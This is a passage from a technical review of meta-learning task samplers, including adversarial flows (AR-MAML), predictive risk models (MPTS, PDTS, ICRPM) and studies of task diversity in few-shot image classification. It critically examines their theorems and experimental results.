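A large λ keeps the generated distribution close to the original one, and AR-MAML becomes ordinary MAML. With a small λ, the adversary can concentrate on a few tasks and the learner neglects the rest. Wang and colleagues first set a fixed limit on the divergence, but then drop it and choose λ directly, so the size of the shift results from training instead of being set by the user.

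The right λ also depends on the scale of the losses. An adversary that could represent any distribution would do best by multiplying each task's original probability by λ/(μ − R(θ, τ)), where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Against learner A from the ten-task example, λ = 0.2 would put 92% of the probability on the hardest task, λ = 1 would put 62% there, and λ = 10 only 13%. If all the losses were ten times smaller, λ = 0.2 would put 36% there instead of 92%.

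Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the generated sine tasks by their entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent share of the original spread:

| Original distribution | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56% | 75% | 76% |
| Normal | 0.8% | 44% | 82% |

Without the penalty, the generated tasks covered only a diagonal band of amplitudes and phases, and the learner did very badly on the original distribution. Wang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.2 in their regression experiments but removed the penalty in their robot experiments by setting λ to 0. In their appendix, a larger λ improved the point robot's results on the original tasks.

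The penalty should also be infinite if the flow no longer covers some part of the original range. This can easily happen, because a planar layer can skew a square of identifiers, and fitting the skewed shape back into the square leaves corners empty. The printed code omits the tasks in these uncovered areas from the part of the penalty that would become infinite, so it penalises the adversary less for dropping them than the formula implies.

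The difficulty of choosing λ is typical of adversarial training. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes balancing the adversary's power as pivotal and notes that doing so adds a sensitive setting to tune. Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, postpones the choice until the test tasks arrive.

### Two theorems that promise little

The convergence theorem relies on a condition that can never hold. It assumes that the objective has bounded second derivatives, that the parameters stay within a bounded set, and that a quantity Δ is below ½ at the equilibrium. Under these assumptions, the distance to a local equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at every step. But the equilibrium requires the flow to be at a local maximum, where Δ is at least (1 + γM)², with γ the flow's step size and M the bound on the second derivatives. Δ is therefore never below 1, so it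 cannot be below ½.

The problem is in the proof, which bounds the size of the adversary's curvature but does not account for its sign. The sign matters because the curvature at a maximum pulls the flow back towards the equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not establish convergence, although the method may well converge in practice, as alternating gradient steps do in simple games such as one with the objective θ² − φ².

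The second theorem bounds the learner's true risk on the generated distribution using K tasks drawn from the original distribution. It assumes that the original distribution is uniform and that the flow generates only tasks within that distribution's range, so it covers only reweighted versions of the training distribution. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to K^(−3/8), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes more than six times as many tasks.

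The margin also grows with the largest possible loss and with how strongly the flow can compress space. The printed version mistakenly squares both factors because the last step of the proof omits a square root. The corrected bound is still very loose. For example, if each of two layers can halve distances and the learner comes from a very simple class with a complexity (pseudo-dimension) of 10, the margin with 10,000 tasks and 95% confidence is more than six times the largest possible loss.

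### Results on original and generated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested AR-MAML on sine curves, an acrobot (a double pendulum) whose two masses vary, and a single pendulum whose mass and length vary. For the acrobot and pendulum, the learner predicts the next state from ten observed transitions. The sine tasks are not comparable with those in the TR-MAML study, because here tall and short curves are equally common in training and phases stop at π. The table gives mean squared errors over all test tasks and then over the worst 50%, for learners whose original task distribution was uniform.

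| System | Test tasks | MAML | TR-MAML | DR-MAML | Group DRO | AR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Original | 0.499 / 0.858 | 0.539 / 0.868 | 0.479 / 0.793 | 0.481 / 0.816 | 0.459 / 0.782 |
| Sine | Generated | 0.508 / 0.883 | 0.548 / 0.879 | 0.499 / 0.836 | 0.502 / 0.826 | 0.405 / 0.671 |
| Acrobot | Original | 0.244 / 0.336 | 0.233 / 0.320 | 0.222 / 0.303 | 0.237 / 0.322 | 0.219 / 0.298 |
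| Acrobot | Generated | 0.243 / 0.341 | 0.238 / 0.320 | 0.235 / 0.325 | 0.244 / 0.333 | 0.230 / 0.306 |
| Pendulum | Original | 0.648 / 0.799 | 0.694 / 0.780 | 0.634 / 0.744 | 0.630 / 0.751 | 0.627 / 0.733 |
| Pendulum | Generated | 0.672 / 0.845 | 0.724 / 0.854 | 0.669 / 0.808 | 0.674 / 0.826 | 0.660 / 0.778 |

On the original tasks, AR-MAML had a lower mean error than plain MAML in all three systems. Its lead over DR-MAML was small, and for tail error on sine curves, it was well within the variation between runs. When the original distribution was normal instead of uniform, DR-MAML had the lower tail error on sine curves and pendulums.

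AR-MAML had its biggest lead on the generated sine tasks, where its tail error was 20% below DR-MAML's. But these tasks come from AR-MAML's own adversary at the end of training, so they are new draws from the distribution AR-MAML had just trained on, while for all the other methods they are a shifted distribution. AR-MAML did better on the generated tasks than on the original ones.

The generated tasks were not especially hard for the other methods either. MAML's mean sine error rose by only 2%, from 0.499 to 0.508. When the original distribution was normal, all five methods had lower errors on the generated sine tasks than on the original ones. It would be fairer to train a new adversary against each finished learner and compare the learners' errors on the tasks it generates.

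The pattern was similar with a conditional neural process in place of MAML. The adversarial version had a tail error of 0.033 on the original sine tasks and 0.029 on the generated tasks, compared with 0.034 and 0.037 for tail-risk training. The choice of learner again affected error far more than the choice of tasks. Mean error on the original tasks was 0.019 with this network and 0.459 with AR-MAML. Over four training runs, AR-MAML also had higher average and tail returns than the other MAML variants in navigation problems with a point robot and a simulated ant.

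### Reading difficulty from the generated distribution

A flow's density can be plotted, which should show which tasks are hard. On sine curves, the adversary assigned higher probability to amplitudes between 3 and 5, in line with earlier findings, and to phases between 0 and 1.

Task difficulty probably doesn't explain why the adversary favours small phases. Reversing the sign of x turns a curve of phase b into one of phase π − b with the same amplitude. Since the inputs are spread evenly from −5 to 5, phases near π are exactly as hard as phases near 0 for any learner that treats positive and negative inputs alike. The adversary seems to have found one of two equally hard regions and missed the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably misses some difficult combinations.

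For the pendulum, the flow gave little probability to two opposite corners, where pendulums are either heavy and long or light and short, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these pendulums are easier to predict. This is surprising for the light, short ones, because the same torque accelerates the lightest and shortest pendulum 64 times as much as the heaviest and longest. Skewing a square also leaves two opposite corners empty, so the pattern may come partly from the limited range of shapes the flow can produce. Measuring the learner's loss on a grid of masses and lengths would show which explanation is right.

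### Why no task leaves the original range

AR-MAML generates new combinations of identifiers but no new kinds of task. Its last step rescales each batch so that the smallest value of every identifier equals the lower limit of a preset range and the largest equals the upper limit. It therefore cannot generate a sine curve of amplitude 8 if the amplitude range stops at 5. Wang and colleagues write that they do not create new synthetic tasks, and they claim robustness to changes in the proportions of existing ones.

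The rescaling, rather than the penalty, keeps the tasks inside the range. The KL divergence is an average over the original tasks, so it penalises a flow for neglecting them but not for adding others. A flow that moved 10% of its probability outside the range and otherwise kept the original proportions would have a divergence of only 0.105. Without the rescaling, the adversary could therefore explore new tasks, but it might produce impossible ones, such as a pendulum with negative mass.

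The rescaling also forces every sine batch to include a curve with the smallest possible amplitude and one with the largest, however easy or hard they are. If the original distribution is normal, the rescaling spreads the tasks out even when the flow leaves them unchanged. In a typical batch of 16 acrobots, the largest value of one of the masses would be about 1.35, and the rescaling moves it to 1.6. Some of AR-MAML's results with normal distributions may therefore come from the rescaling rather than the adversary.

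Like RoML, the method requires tasks that can be described by a few numbers and generated on demand. A simulator can produce a pendulum of any mass and length, but a hospital cannot create a patient with chosen characteristics. Wang and colleagues name few-shot image classification as a case where these numbers, called task identifiers, may be unavailable. Numbering the classes would not help, because classes with adjacent numbers may have nothing in common.

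### Generators that look for solvable tasks

Impossible tasks are a problem for generators too. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, object that adversarial methods typically assume every sampled environment is solvable. Their method, GoFlow, also uses a flow, but trains it to raise the policy's return. It adds a reward for entropy, to keep the flow from settling on a few easy environments, and a penalty for changing the flow too quickly.

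Without that penalty, the best distribution for a given policy would be proportional to exp(J/α), where J is the return in an environment and α is the weight on entropy. If the returns in two environments differed by α, the easier one would be about 2.7 times as likely, so GoFlow gives the least weight to the tasks an adversary would seek out. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, widening the range of training environments only while the policy succeeds often enough.

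Curtis and colleagues scored each policy by the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn environments in which its return exceeded a set threshold. GoFlow matched or beat uniform sampling and three other learned samplers on several simulated robots. It did particularly well when the solvable environments were off-centre or formed an irregular region. None of the methods it was compared with was adversarial, so the results do not show which kind of generator is better when every environment is solvable.

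Flows can also handle far more than two identifiers. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a heating controller with a flow over 25 properties of a building and its heating system. Their flow favours settings where the controller does well, with a bonus for settings the flow has rarely generated and a penalty for physically implausible ones. In the standard simulated room, running costs were 8.7% higher than for a controller trained only on that room, but in a room with different properties they were 51.4% lower. Comparison with a controller trained on evenly sampled rooms would show how much of this saving comes from the flow rather than from variety alone.

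## Predicting which tasks are hard before training on them

DR-MAML and CVaR-ML find hard tasks by testing the learner on more tasks than they use to update it. If they test it on 40 tasks per round and use 20, then 10,000 tested tasks go unused over 500 rounds. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues replaced these tests with predictions. Their method, MPTS, trains a small network to predict the learner's loss on a task from the task's identifier, so it can compare many candidate tasks without running the learner on any of them. MPTS chooses among ordinary draws from the task distribution, unlike the adversary in AR-MAML, which generates its own tasks.

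### A small model of the learner's losses

MPTS draws its first batch at random and then repeats four steps:

1. Update the risk model on the identifiers and losses from the last batch.
2. Draw a pool of candidate identifiers from the task distribution.
3. Predict each candidate's loss several times, and compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the predictions.
4. Train the learner on the candidates with the highest scores γ₀m + γ₁s, and record their losses for the next round.

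The learner computes the losses in step 4 anyway, so the risk model's training data cost nothing extra.

The risk model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed summary of its data together with the uncertainty in that summary. Its encoder turns each pair of identifier and loss into a vector, averages the vectors, and outputs a normal distribution over a summary z of how losses currently vary between tasks. Its decoder combines a random draw of z with a candidate's identifier to predict that candidate's loss. If different draws of z give very different predictions, the model is uncertain about the task. Training maximises

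E[Σᵢ ln p(ℓᵢ | τᵢ, z)] − β KL(q(z | latest batch) ‖ q(z | previous batch))

where ℓᵢ is the loss on task τᵢ and q is the encoder's distribution over z. The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second keeps the summary from changing abruptly between batches. For sine curves and robots, the encoder's hidden layers have only ten units each.

Uncertainty can change which task gets chosen. With the weights used for sine curves, γ₀ = 1 on predicted risk and γ₁ = 3 on uncertainty, a task with a predicted risk of 2.0 ± 0.1 scores 2.3, while one with 1.5 ± 0.4 scores 2.7. Giving weight to uncertainty helps because the risk model learns only from tasks the sampler has chosen. If it wrongly predicts that heavy robots are easy, the sampler avoids them and the error persists. DR-MAML does not have this problem because it tests a fresh random draw of tasks in every round. In the sine experiments,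 larger weights on uncertainty lowered the mean error, but choosing tasks by uncertainty alone gave worse results.

If MPTS predicted task difficulty perfectly and put no weight on uncertainty, choosing 16 of 32 candidates would be the same as running DR-MAML on the worst 50% of tasks. MPTS therefore has roughly the same objective as DR-MAML, and the main question is how accurate its predictions are.

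### Does the ranking survive an update?

MPTS only needs to rank tasks correctly, not to predict their exact losses. But it learns from losses measured before the latest update and uses them to choose tasks for the learner after that update, so the ranking must not change much in between. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give a condition for this. Take K tasks, and let δ be the smallest difference between any two of their losses. Let G limit the gradient of each task's loss, M be the size of the gradient used for the update, and σ measure the noise in it. With probability at least 1 − ξ, all K tasks keep their order if the step size η satisfies

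η ≤ δ / (2GM + σG √(8 ln(K(K − 1)/(2ξ))))

Without noise, one update changes each task's loss by at most ηGM, to a first approximation, so it changes the difference between two losses by at most 2ηGM. If that is less than the smallest difference between any two tasks' losses, the update can't change the order of the tasks by loss.

This condition is very strict. If 32 losses fall at random within some range, the smallest difference between any two of them is on average about a thousandth of that range. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because swaps only matter between a task that the sampler chooses and one that it rejects. The theorem concerns true losses and does not limit the risk model's errors. A second theorem, on convergence, does not account for these errors either, because it assumes that the sampler knows the exact ranking before each update. It also assumes that the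 step size shrinks towards zero.

On sine curves, the correlation between the risk model's predicted losses and the actual losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 but fell during training. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task described below, it peaked above 0.6 and settled near 0.3. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the batches become less varied as the learner converges, giving the risk model less to learn from. They calculated the correlation only over the chosen tasks, which all had high scores, so it probably understates how well the model separates easy tasks from hard ones.

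On sine curves, selecting tasks with these predictions worked as well as selecting them by measured difficulty. MPTS, DR-MAML and a third method that stores earlier hard tasks had the lowest final mean and tail errors. MPTS took 14% longer than ordinary training, and DR-MAML took 70% longer.

### Images without natural identifiers

Sets of image classes have no obvious identifier, so Wang, Xiao and colleagues made one with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They passed the names of a task's five classes through CLIP's text encoder and used the resulting vectors as the identifier. They also used CLIP as the learner, keeping its own parameters fixed and training only its prompts, which are vectors added to its inputs.

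In each round, MPTS predicted the losses of eight tasks and trained on four. The learner was tested on classes that did not occur in training, and saw one example of each. On six variants of ImageNet, MPTS raised accuracy over average-risk training by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points on the worst 10% of tasks and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on average. Its gains over measured selection were smaller, at 0.5 to 1.0 points on the worst 10% and 0.2 to 0.8 points on average. In one of these experiments, measured selection increased running time by 33% and memory use by 61%, while MPTS increased each by 1%.

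A second experiment tested CLIP on images outside the training distribution. The researchers tuned its prompts on 16 ordinary ImageNet photographs per class and treated each photograph as a task. This is fine-tuning rather than meta-learning, because the learner does not adapt to a support set. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on the worst 10%, then the mean.

| Test images | Average-risk training | Measured tail selection | MPTS |
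|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.7 / 70.8 | 32.2 / 70.9 | 32.5 / 71.2 |
| ImageNet-A (confusing photographs) | 15.4 / 49.9 | 15.5 / 48.4 | 18.4 / 51.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 26.2 / 76.9 | 28.0 / 77.4 | 28.2 / 77.6 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 12.2 / 48.9 | 13.2 / 48.9 | 13.6 / 49.6 |
| ImageNet-V (newly collected photographs) | 24.7 / 64.0 | 25.5 / 63.9 | 26.0 / 64.6 |

MPTS scores highest in every comparison, but it is far ahead of measured selection in the tail only on ImageNet-A. These gains do not follow from any theorem about reweighting, because sketches and artworks lie outside the support of the training distribution.

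The worst 10% here must refer to groups of images, such as classes. A learner with a mean accuracy of 71% gets 29% of individual images wrong, so its accuracy on the worst 10% of individual images would be zero. MPTS selected hard images in training, but the test measured performance on hard groups. The two probably overlap, but minimising loss on hard images does not guarantee good performance on hard groups.

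### Large pools and narrow batches

A much larger pool of candidate tasks can ruin the learner, even though predicting their difficulty takes little compute. Qu and colleagues found that MPTS collapsed on Walker2dVel, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run at a target speed between 0 and 2, when the pool was eight times the batch size. On sine curves, a pool of that size also gave worse results than a moderate one.

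This happens because the chosen tasks become too similar. If higher target speeds are always harder, the 20 hardest of 40 candidates cover roughly the speeds above 1, but the 20 hardest of 160 cover only those above about 1.75. Qu and colleagues prove that if difficulty has a single peak, the probability that all chosen tasks lie close to it approaches one as the pool grows. The learner then trains repeatedly on almost the same task and neglects the rest.

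The original MPTS limits this in reinforcement learning by filling half of each batch at random. For a batch of 20, it draws 30 candidates, keeps 10 at random and adds the 10 with the highest scores among the other 20. Even with perfect predictions, this only raises the share of the batch that comes from the hardest half of tasks from 50% to 75%. According to Qu and colleagues, this mixing reduces the problem, but performance still gets worse as the pool grows.

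Their own method, PDTS, scores whole batches instead of single tasks. It looks for the batch that maximises

Σᵢ ℓ̂ᵢ + γ Σᵢⱼ ‖τᵢ − τⱼ‖²

where ℓ̂ᵢ is the predicted loss on task τᵢ and the second sum rewards distance between the identifiers of each pair. Suppose the sampler has to pick two of three sine curves, with amplitudes of 5, 4.9 and 1 and predicted losses of 3, 2.9 and 1. Without the second sum, it picks the two tall curves. Once γ exceeds about 0.12, it picks the curves of amplitude 5 and 1 instead. The result therefore depends on γ and on the units of the identifiers. Squared distances also reward extremes more than even coverage, since with a single identifier they are largest when half of the batch lies at each end of the range and nothing lies in the middle.

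PDTS also handles uncertainty more simply than MPTS. It draws the summary z once per round and uses it to predict every candidate's loss, so random variation in z leads it to try different tasks in different rounds. This avoids repeated predictions and the need to set γ₁. The default pool is 64 times the batch size, or 1,280 candidates for a batch of 20 tasks. Finding the best batch exactly is computationally intractable, so PDTS uses an approximate search.

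Qu and colleagues report that PDTS beat the other methods by more than 15% on the worst 10% of tasks in all but one of their MAML environments. They also tested it in domain randomisation, where a policy trains in many simulated environments with different physical properties and must then work in a new one without adapting. PDTS matched ordinary training's best average return with 2.4 times fewer steps in Pusher, a robot-arm problem, and 1.3 times fewer in LunarLander. Its return on the worst 10% of LunarLander tasks was 73% higher than ordinary training's. Percentage differences in return need care because adding a constant to every reward would change them without changing any policy's behaviour.

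### Predictions that are one update late

MPTS learns to reproduce the losses that the learner had before its latest update, so even a perfect model of those losses can rank tasks wrongly. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on this timing problem, which a larger or more varied pool does not solve.

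The two tasks used earlier, with losses F₁ = θ² and F₂ = (θ − 2)² + 1, show how this happens. At θ = 1.2, the losses are 1.44 and 1.64, so the second task is harder and the learner trains on it. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to 1.36, where the losses are 1.85 and 1.41. The first task is now harder, but a sampler that uses the old losses chooses the second task again.

Wen and colleagues bound the average error of the late predictions:

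E|ℓ̂ₜ(τ) − ℓₜ₊₁(τ)| ≤ √(ε_app + ε_gen) + LηG

The square root covers the risk model's errors from its limited flexibility (ε_app) and from the small number of tasks it learns from (ε_gen). The lag term, LηG, is an upper bound on how far the losses can move in one update. Here L is the highest rate at which a loss can change with the learner's parameters, η is the learning rate and G is the largest gradient. If L and G are both 10 and η is 0.001, the lag adds at most 0.1. A more accurate risk model or more data would not reduce this term. The original MPTS analysis contained a similar split, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledged there that changes in the ranking cause an error MPTS cannot remove.

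The bound gives a weak numerical guarantee. With a batch of 20 tasks and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is at least 78% of the largest possible loss. The proof also assumes that the tasks in the batch are independent draws from the full task distribution, but the sampler chooses hard ones. In addition, the lag term does not measure errors in the ranking. If an update lowers every loss by 0.1, all the predictions are wrong by 0.1 but the ranking is still correct. The lag harms the ranking only when it affects some tasks more than others, as in the two-task example.

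### Looking one step ahead

The new risk model, ICRPM, learns to predict the next losses instead of the last ones. It takes the latest batch of task identifiers and losses, together with the identifier of a candidate task, and outputs the candidate's expected loss after the update. The latest batch helps predict this loss because the learner has just trained on those tasks, so similar tasks are likely to become easier. ICRPM uses a transformer, which learns which of the earlier tasks are most relevant to each candidate.

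The model trains on pairs of consecutive batches. It takes the first batch as input and predicts the losses in the second, which are already known by then. A sliding window keeps the three latest pairs, weighted 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 so that older pairs count for less. With 20 tasks per batch, this provides 60 losses to learn from instead of 20, without any new trials.

The theoretical case for looking ahead rests on a first-order estimate of each new loss, which adds the gradient times the change in θ to the old loss. In the example, θ changes by 0.16, so the estimates are 1.44 + 2.4 × 0.16 = 1.82 for the first task and 1.64 − 1.6 × 0.16 = 1.38 for the second. Both are only about 0.03 too low, and they put the tasks in the right order. Wen and colleagues show that if ICRPM's predictions differ from such estimates by ε on average, their error is at most

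ε + (β/2) η²G²

where β limits how fast the gradient changes. Halving the learning rate halves the old lag term but divides the second term here by four. However, ICRPM never computes these gradients and has to infer the change from past batches. The result assumes that it does so well, and gives no guarantee that ε will be smaller than the lag it replaces. The researchers expect less reliable predictions after abrupt updates, with noisy rewards, or for kinds of task that rarely appear in recent batches.

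On sine curves, Wen and colleagues found that ICRPM ranked tasks more accurately than MPTS throughout training. It also had the lowest error on average and on the worst 50%, 30% and 10% of tasks. MPTS did poorly in this comparison, although it had been among the best methods in the MPTS paper's sine experiments.

Tests on LunarLander suggest that looking ahead matters more than the other changes. MPTS with the same three-batch window still did worse than ICRPM, while a simpler network that looked ahead did better than MPTS. ICRPM also beat PDTS, both when it chose tasks by predicted loss alone and when it added a reward for diversity.

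### Robot control and the lander

The main comparison covers three MAML environments and two domain-randomisation problems. In HalfCheetahVel and Walker2dVel, the identifier is a target speed, and in ReacherPos it is the location a robot arm must reach. LunarLander varies the main engine's strength between 4 and 20. ErgoReacher varies the damping and maximum torque of four joints. The table gives the average return on the worst 10% of tasks, with standard errors over ten training runs. Higher is better, including for negative returns.

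| Environment | Average-risk training | Measured tail selection | MPTS | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −195.5 ± 8.4 | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −180.2 ± 6.4 |
| Walker2dVel | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −26.0 ± 14.7 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −1.5 ± 7.2 |
| ReacherPos | −31.1 ± 5.4 | −26.5 ± 5.6 | −33.2 ± 8.0 | −27.8 ± 3.8 |
| LunarLander | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 265.8 ± 2.1 |
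| ErgoReacher | 70.1 ± 1.4 | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 75.7 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

ICRPM has the best result in four of the five environments, but many of the gaps could be due to chance. A difference is unlikely to be due to chance if it is more than twice its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two methods' squared standard errors. By this test, ICRPM clearly beats MPTS only on LunarLander, where the difference is 14.0 with a standard error of 4.6. ErgoReacher is borderline, with a difference of 2.6 and a standard error of 1.3. The 26-point gap on Walker2dVel falls short because its standard error is 20. On ReacherPos, none of the differences between the four methods is clear.

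ICRPM and MPTS both clearly outperform average-risk training on HalfCheetahVel, LunarLander and ErgoReacher. MPTS's developers had reported gains of more than 20% on the worst 10% of tasks in all their MAML environments, but here it did slightly worse than average-risk training on ReacherPos. Qi Wang and Yun Qu co-authored all three studies of predictive sampling, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

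The LunarLander result may also slightly overstate how well ICRPM performs. Wen and colleagues tried windows of one, two, three and eight batches on LunarLander and chose three because it gave the best return on the worst 10% of tasks. They used the same window in the other four environments, which are therefore a fairer test of that setting.

Predicting which tasks are hard takes less time than measuring their difficulty. On Walker2dVel, measured tail selection took 1.34 times as long as average-risk training, while MPTS took 1.07 times as long and ICRPM 1.08 times. A complete MAML run took about 11.6 hours with measured selection and 8.7 hours with the others. The savings should be greater where trials are slower, as with real robots.

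### When training on hard tasks makes the tail worse

On LunarLander, measured selection trained on the hardest tasks but had a lower return on them than average-risk training, 96.8 compared with 185.5. This difference of 89 has a standard error of 48, just short of the threshold above. On the worst 50% of tasks, the difference is 59 with a standard error of 29, slightly over the threshold. Wang, Xiao and colleagues had found the same pattern in their LunarLander experiments, so it is probably real.

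They blame unsolvable tasks, which measured selection keeps choosing because their returns stay low. This cannot be the whole explanation. ICRPM's average return was 265.8 on the worst 10% of engine strengths, close to its average of 285.3 on the worst 50%, so most of these tasks must be solvable. They may be too hard early in training, when a lander that can barely control a strong engine learns little from crashing with a weak one. The easier tasks that measured selection discards may teach skills that the harder ones require. MPTS also favoured weak engines, but it tried the whole range early in training. One could test this explanation by starting with ordinary training and switching to measured selection later, as Rufolo and colleagues did in system identification.

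The methods may also differ in how strongly they favour hard tasks. ICRPM keeps the top two thirds of its candidates, so even perfect predictions would make the hardest tasks only 1.5 times as common as in ordinary training. In the earlier MPTS experiments, measured selection discarded half of the tasks it tried, which makes the hardest ones twice as common. If Wen and colleagues kept that setting, some of ICRPM's advantage may come from milder selection rather than better predictions. Having both methods discard the same share of tasks would separate the two effects.

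Luck is another possible cause, as it was for CVaR-ML, because selecting tasks by their measured difficulty picks unlucky trials as well as hard tasks. A risk model averages out some of this luck by combining results from many tasks with similar identifiers. This works only if tasks with similar identifiers are similarly difficult, which Qu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

Measured selection also performed poorly on engines outside the training range. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested engine strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All methods did poorly with the weakest engines, although MPTS did best in the difficult cases. Measured selection gave erratic results even with the strongest engines, which should be easy. In a similar test by Qu and colleagues, PDTS lost the least performance outside the range, particularly with weak engines. As with AdMRL, the new tasks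 resemble the hard ones that the sampler selects more often in training, so testing on tasks from a gap in the middle of the training range would be more demanding.

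## Comparing task samplers in few-shot image classification

Predictive samplers can find hard tasks with little compute, but that doesn't show hard tasks are the best ones to train on. Four studies from 2021 to 2023 compared hard tasks with other choices in few-shot image classification. Each study kept the learner fixed and changed only the task sampler, the rule that selects the learner's training tasks.

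Class-uniform sampling, the usual method, gives every class the same chance of appearing in a task. Most tasks sampled this way are of medium difficulty, so easy and hard tasks are less common. Unless noted otherwise, the tasks below have five classes with one labelled example each, so guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

### Measuring the diversity of tasks

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, asked whether more varied training tasks produce a better meta-learner. They compared eight samplers:

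- class-uniform sampling
- a single task, with the same classes in every batch
- a single batch of different tasks, used throughout training
- one new task per batch, copied to fill the batch
- one new task per batch, without copies
- hard-task mining, which fills half of each batch with the hardest tasks seen earlier and the other half at random
- diverse sampling with a fixed network, which favours classes that a pretrained network represents very differently
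- diverse sampling with the current network, which uses the learner itself for this comparison

When a sampler repeats a task, it reuses the same classes but draws new images and shuffles the labels, so the learner cannot simply memorise the answers.

Their diversity score uses a network that turns each class into a vector. The score for a set of classes is the determinant of the matrix of dot products between their vectors, which equals the squared volume the vectors span. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a dot product of 1 with themselves and 0.6 with each other, so two classes with these vectors score 1 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Two vectors of length 1 score 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are identical. Doubling the length of one vector multiplies the score by four.

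The same calculation can be used to compare the tasks in a batch, using each task's average class vector, and then to compare whole batches. Kumar and colleagues calculated the overall score from five batches of eight tasks and scaled it so that class-uniform sampling scores 1. The four repetitive samplers score 0 or very close to it, hard-task mining scores 1.69, and the two diverse samplers score 12.40 (current network) and 12.86 (fixed network).

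Making each of the five batch vectors 29% longer multiplies the squared volume by almost 13, so a score of 12.86 does not mean thirteen times as much variety. The score also falls to zero if any two of the five batches are identical, so it cannot distinguish a learner that trains on one task from a learner that trains on a fixed batch of 32, although their results are very different.

### What repetition costs

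Kumar and colleagues trained six kinds of learner and tested each on the same 1,024 held-out tasks per dataset. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to class-uniform sampling, in percentage points, averaged over the six learners. tieredImageNet is similar to mini-ImageNet but larger, with 351 training classes instead of 64.

| Sampler | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
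| Single task | −19.4 | −12.8 | −15.1 |
| Single batch | −4.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| One new task per batch, copied | −1.3 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| One new task per batch, no copies | −5.3 | −11.9 | −11.9 |
| Hard-task mining | −1.4 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
| Diverse, fixed network | −1.0 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Diverse, current network | −0.9 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that a handful of repeated tasks works about as well as class-uniform sampling, but they note in a figure caption that nearly all the alternatives are significantly worse. Both statements can be true because comparing two learners on the same 1,024 tasks reveals even small differences. For MAML, using a single batch lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on mini-ImageNet, 1.2 on Omniglot and 1.5 on tieredImageNet. Even a small drop can matter where accuracy is high, as on Omniglot, where MAML's error rate rose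 from 1.6% to 2.8%.

There are also large differences between learners that the averages do not show. The next table gives percentage accuracy with class-uniform sampling, a single batch and hard-task mining, in that order. Reptile is a simplified relative of MAML. Matching networks label an image by its similarity to the support images, MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine to each task, and CNAPs uses the support set to adjust some of a classifier's parameters.

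| Learner | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 98.4 / 97.2 / 97.7 | 48.9 / 48.8 / 48.3 | 51.9 / 50.4 / 49.0 |
| Reptile | 94.6 / 93.8 / 93.9 | 41.4 / 40.8 / 40.4 | 50.4 / 48.8 / 50.1 |
| Prototypical networks | 97.8 / 96.7 / 97.2 | 48.6 / 47.3 / 47.5 | 49.2 / 48.1 / 45.3 |
| Matching networks | 94.7 / 76.1 / 93.5 | 43.8 / 42.2 / 43.1 | 42.2 / 42.0 / 41.6 |
| MetaOptNet | 98.0 / 97.1 / 96.1 | 55.0 / 53.5 / 47.1 | 49.5 / 48.5 / 46.1 |
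| CNAPs | 95.0 / 91.1 / 91.5 | 64.5 / 60.9 / 59.6 | 65.2 / 60.1 / 59.7 |

The good results with a single batch are less surprising given how many classes it covers. Kumar and colleagues describe the batch as a tiny fragment of the data, but its 32 random sets of five classes include about 59 of the 64 classes in mini-ImageNet. The sampler keeps drawing new images from these classes, so the learner still has access to most of the dataset. It misses nearly all the possible combinations of classes, but these seem to matter little. Training on a single task leaves out 59 of the 64 classes and lowers MAML's score by 12 points. CNAPs trained with 16 tasks per batch, which cover only about 47 classes, and its score fell more than the other learners' scores on mini-ImageNet.

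Results on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten image collections, also suggest that coverage is important. The learners trained on eight collections, and the other two, traffic signs and everyday scenes, were used only for testing. A batch of 16 tasks contains at most 80 classes, far too few to represent eight collections. Training on a single batch reduced accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the eight training collections and 5.0 points on the two new ones, excluding MAML, which stayed close to guessing on most collections. These losses contradict the abstract's claim that task diversity brings no benefit.

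Copying one task to fill the batch worked much better than using it once. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the repetition, but copying also gives the learner many times more images per update. With longer training and no copies, prototypical networks and MetaOptNet matched or beat their results with copies on all three datasets. Reptile still did much worse without copies, so the amount of training explains only part of the gap.

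### Hard and diverse tasks did not raise the average

Hard-task mining reduced average accuracy on all three datasets. MetaOptNet lost almost 8 points on mini-ImageNet, while MAML lost less than 1. Accuracy rose in some cases, including from 90.2% to 91.6% for MetaOptNet on Omniglot tasks with 20 characters.

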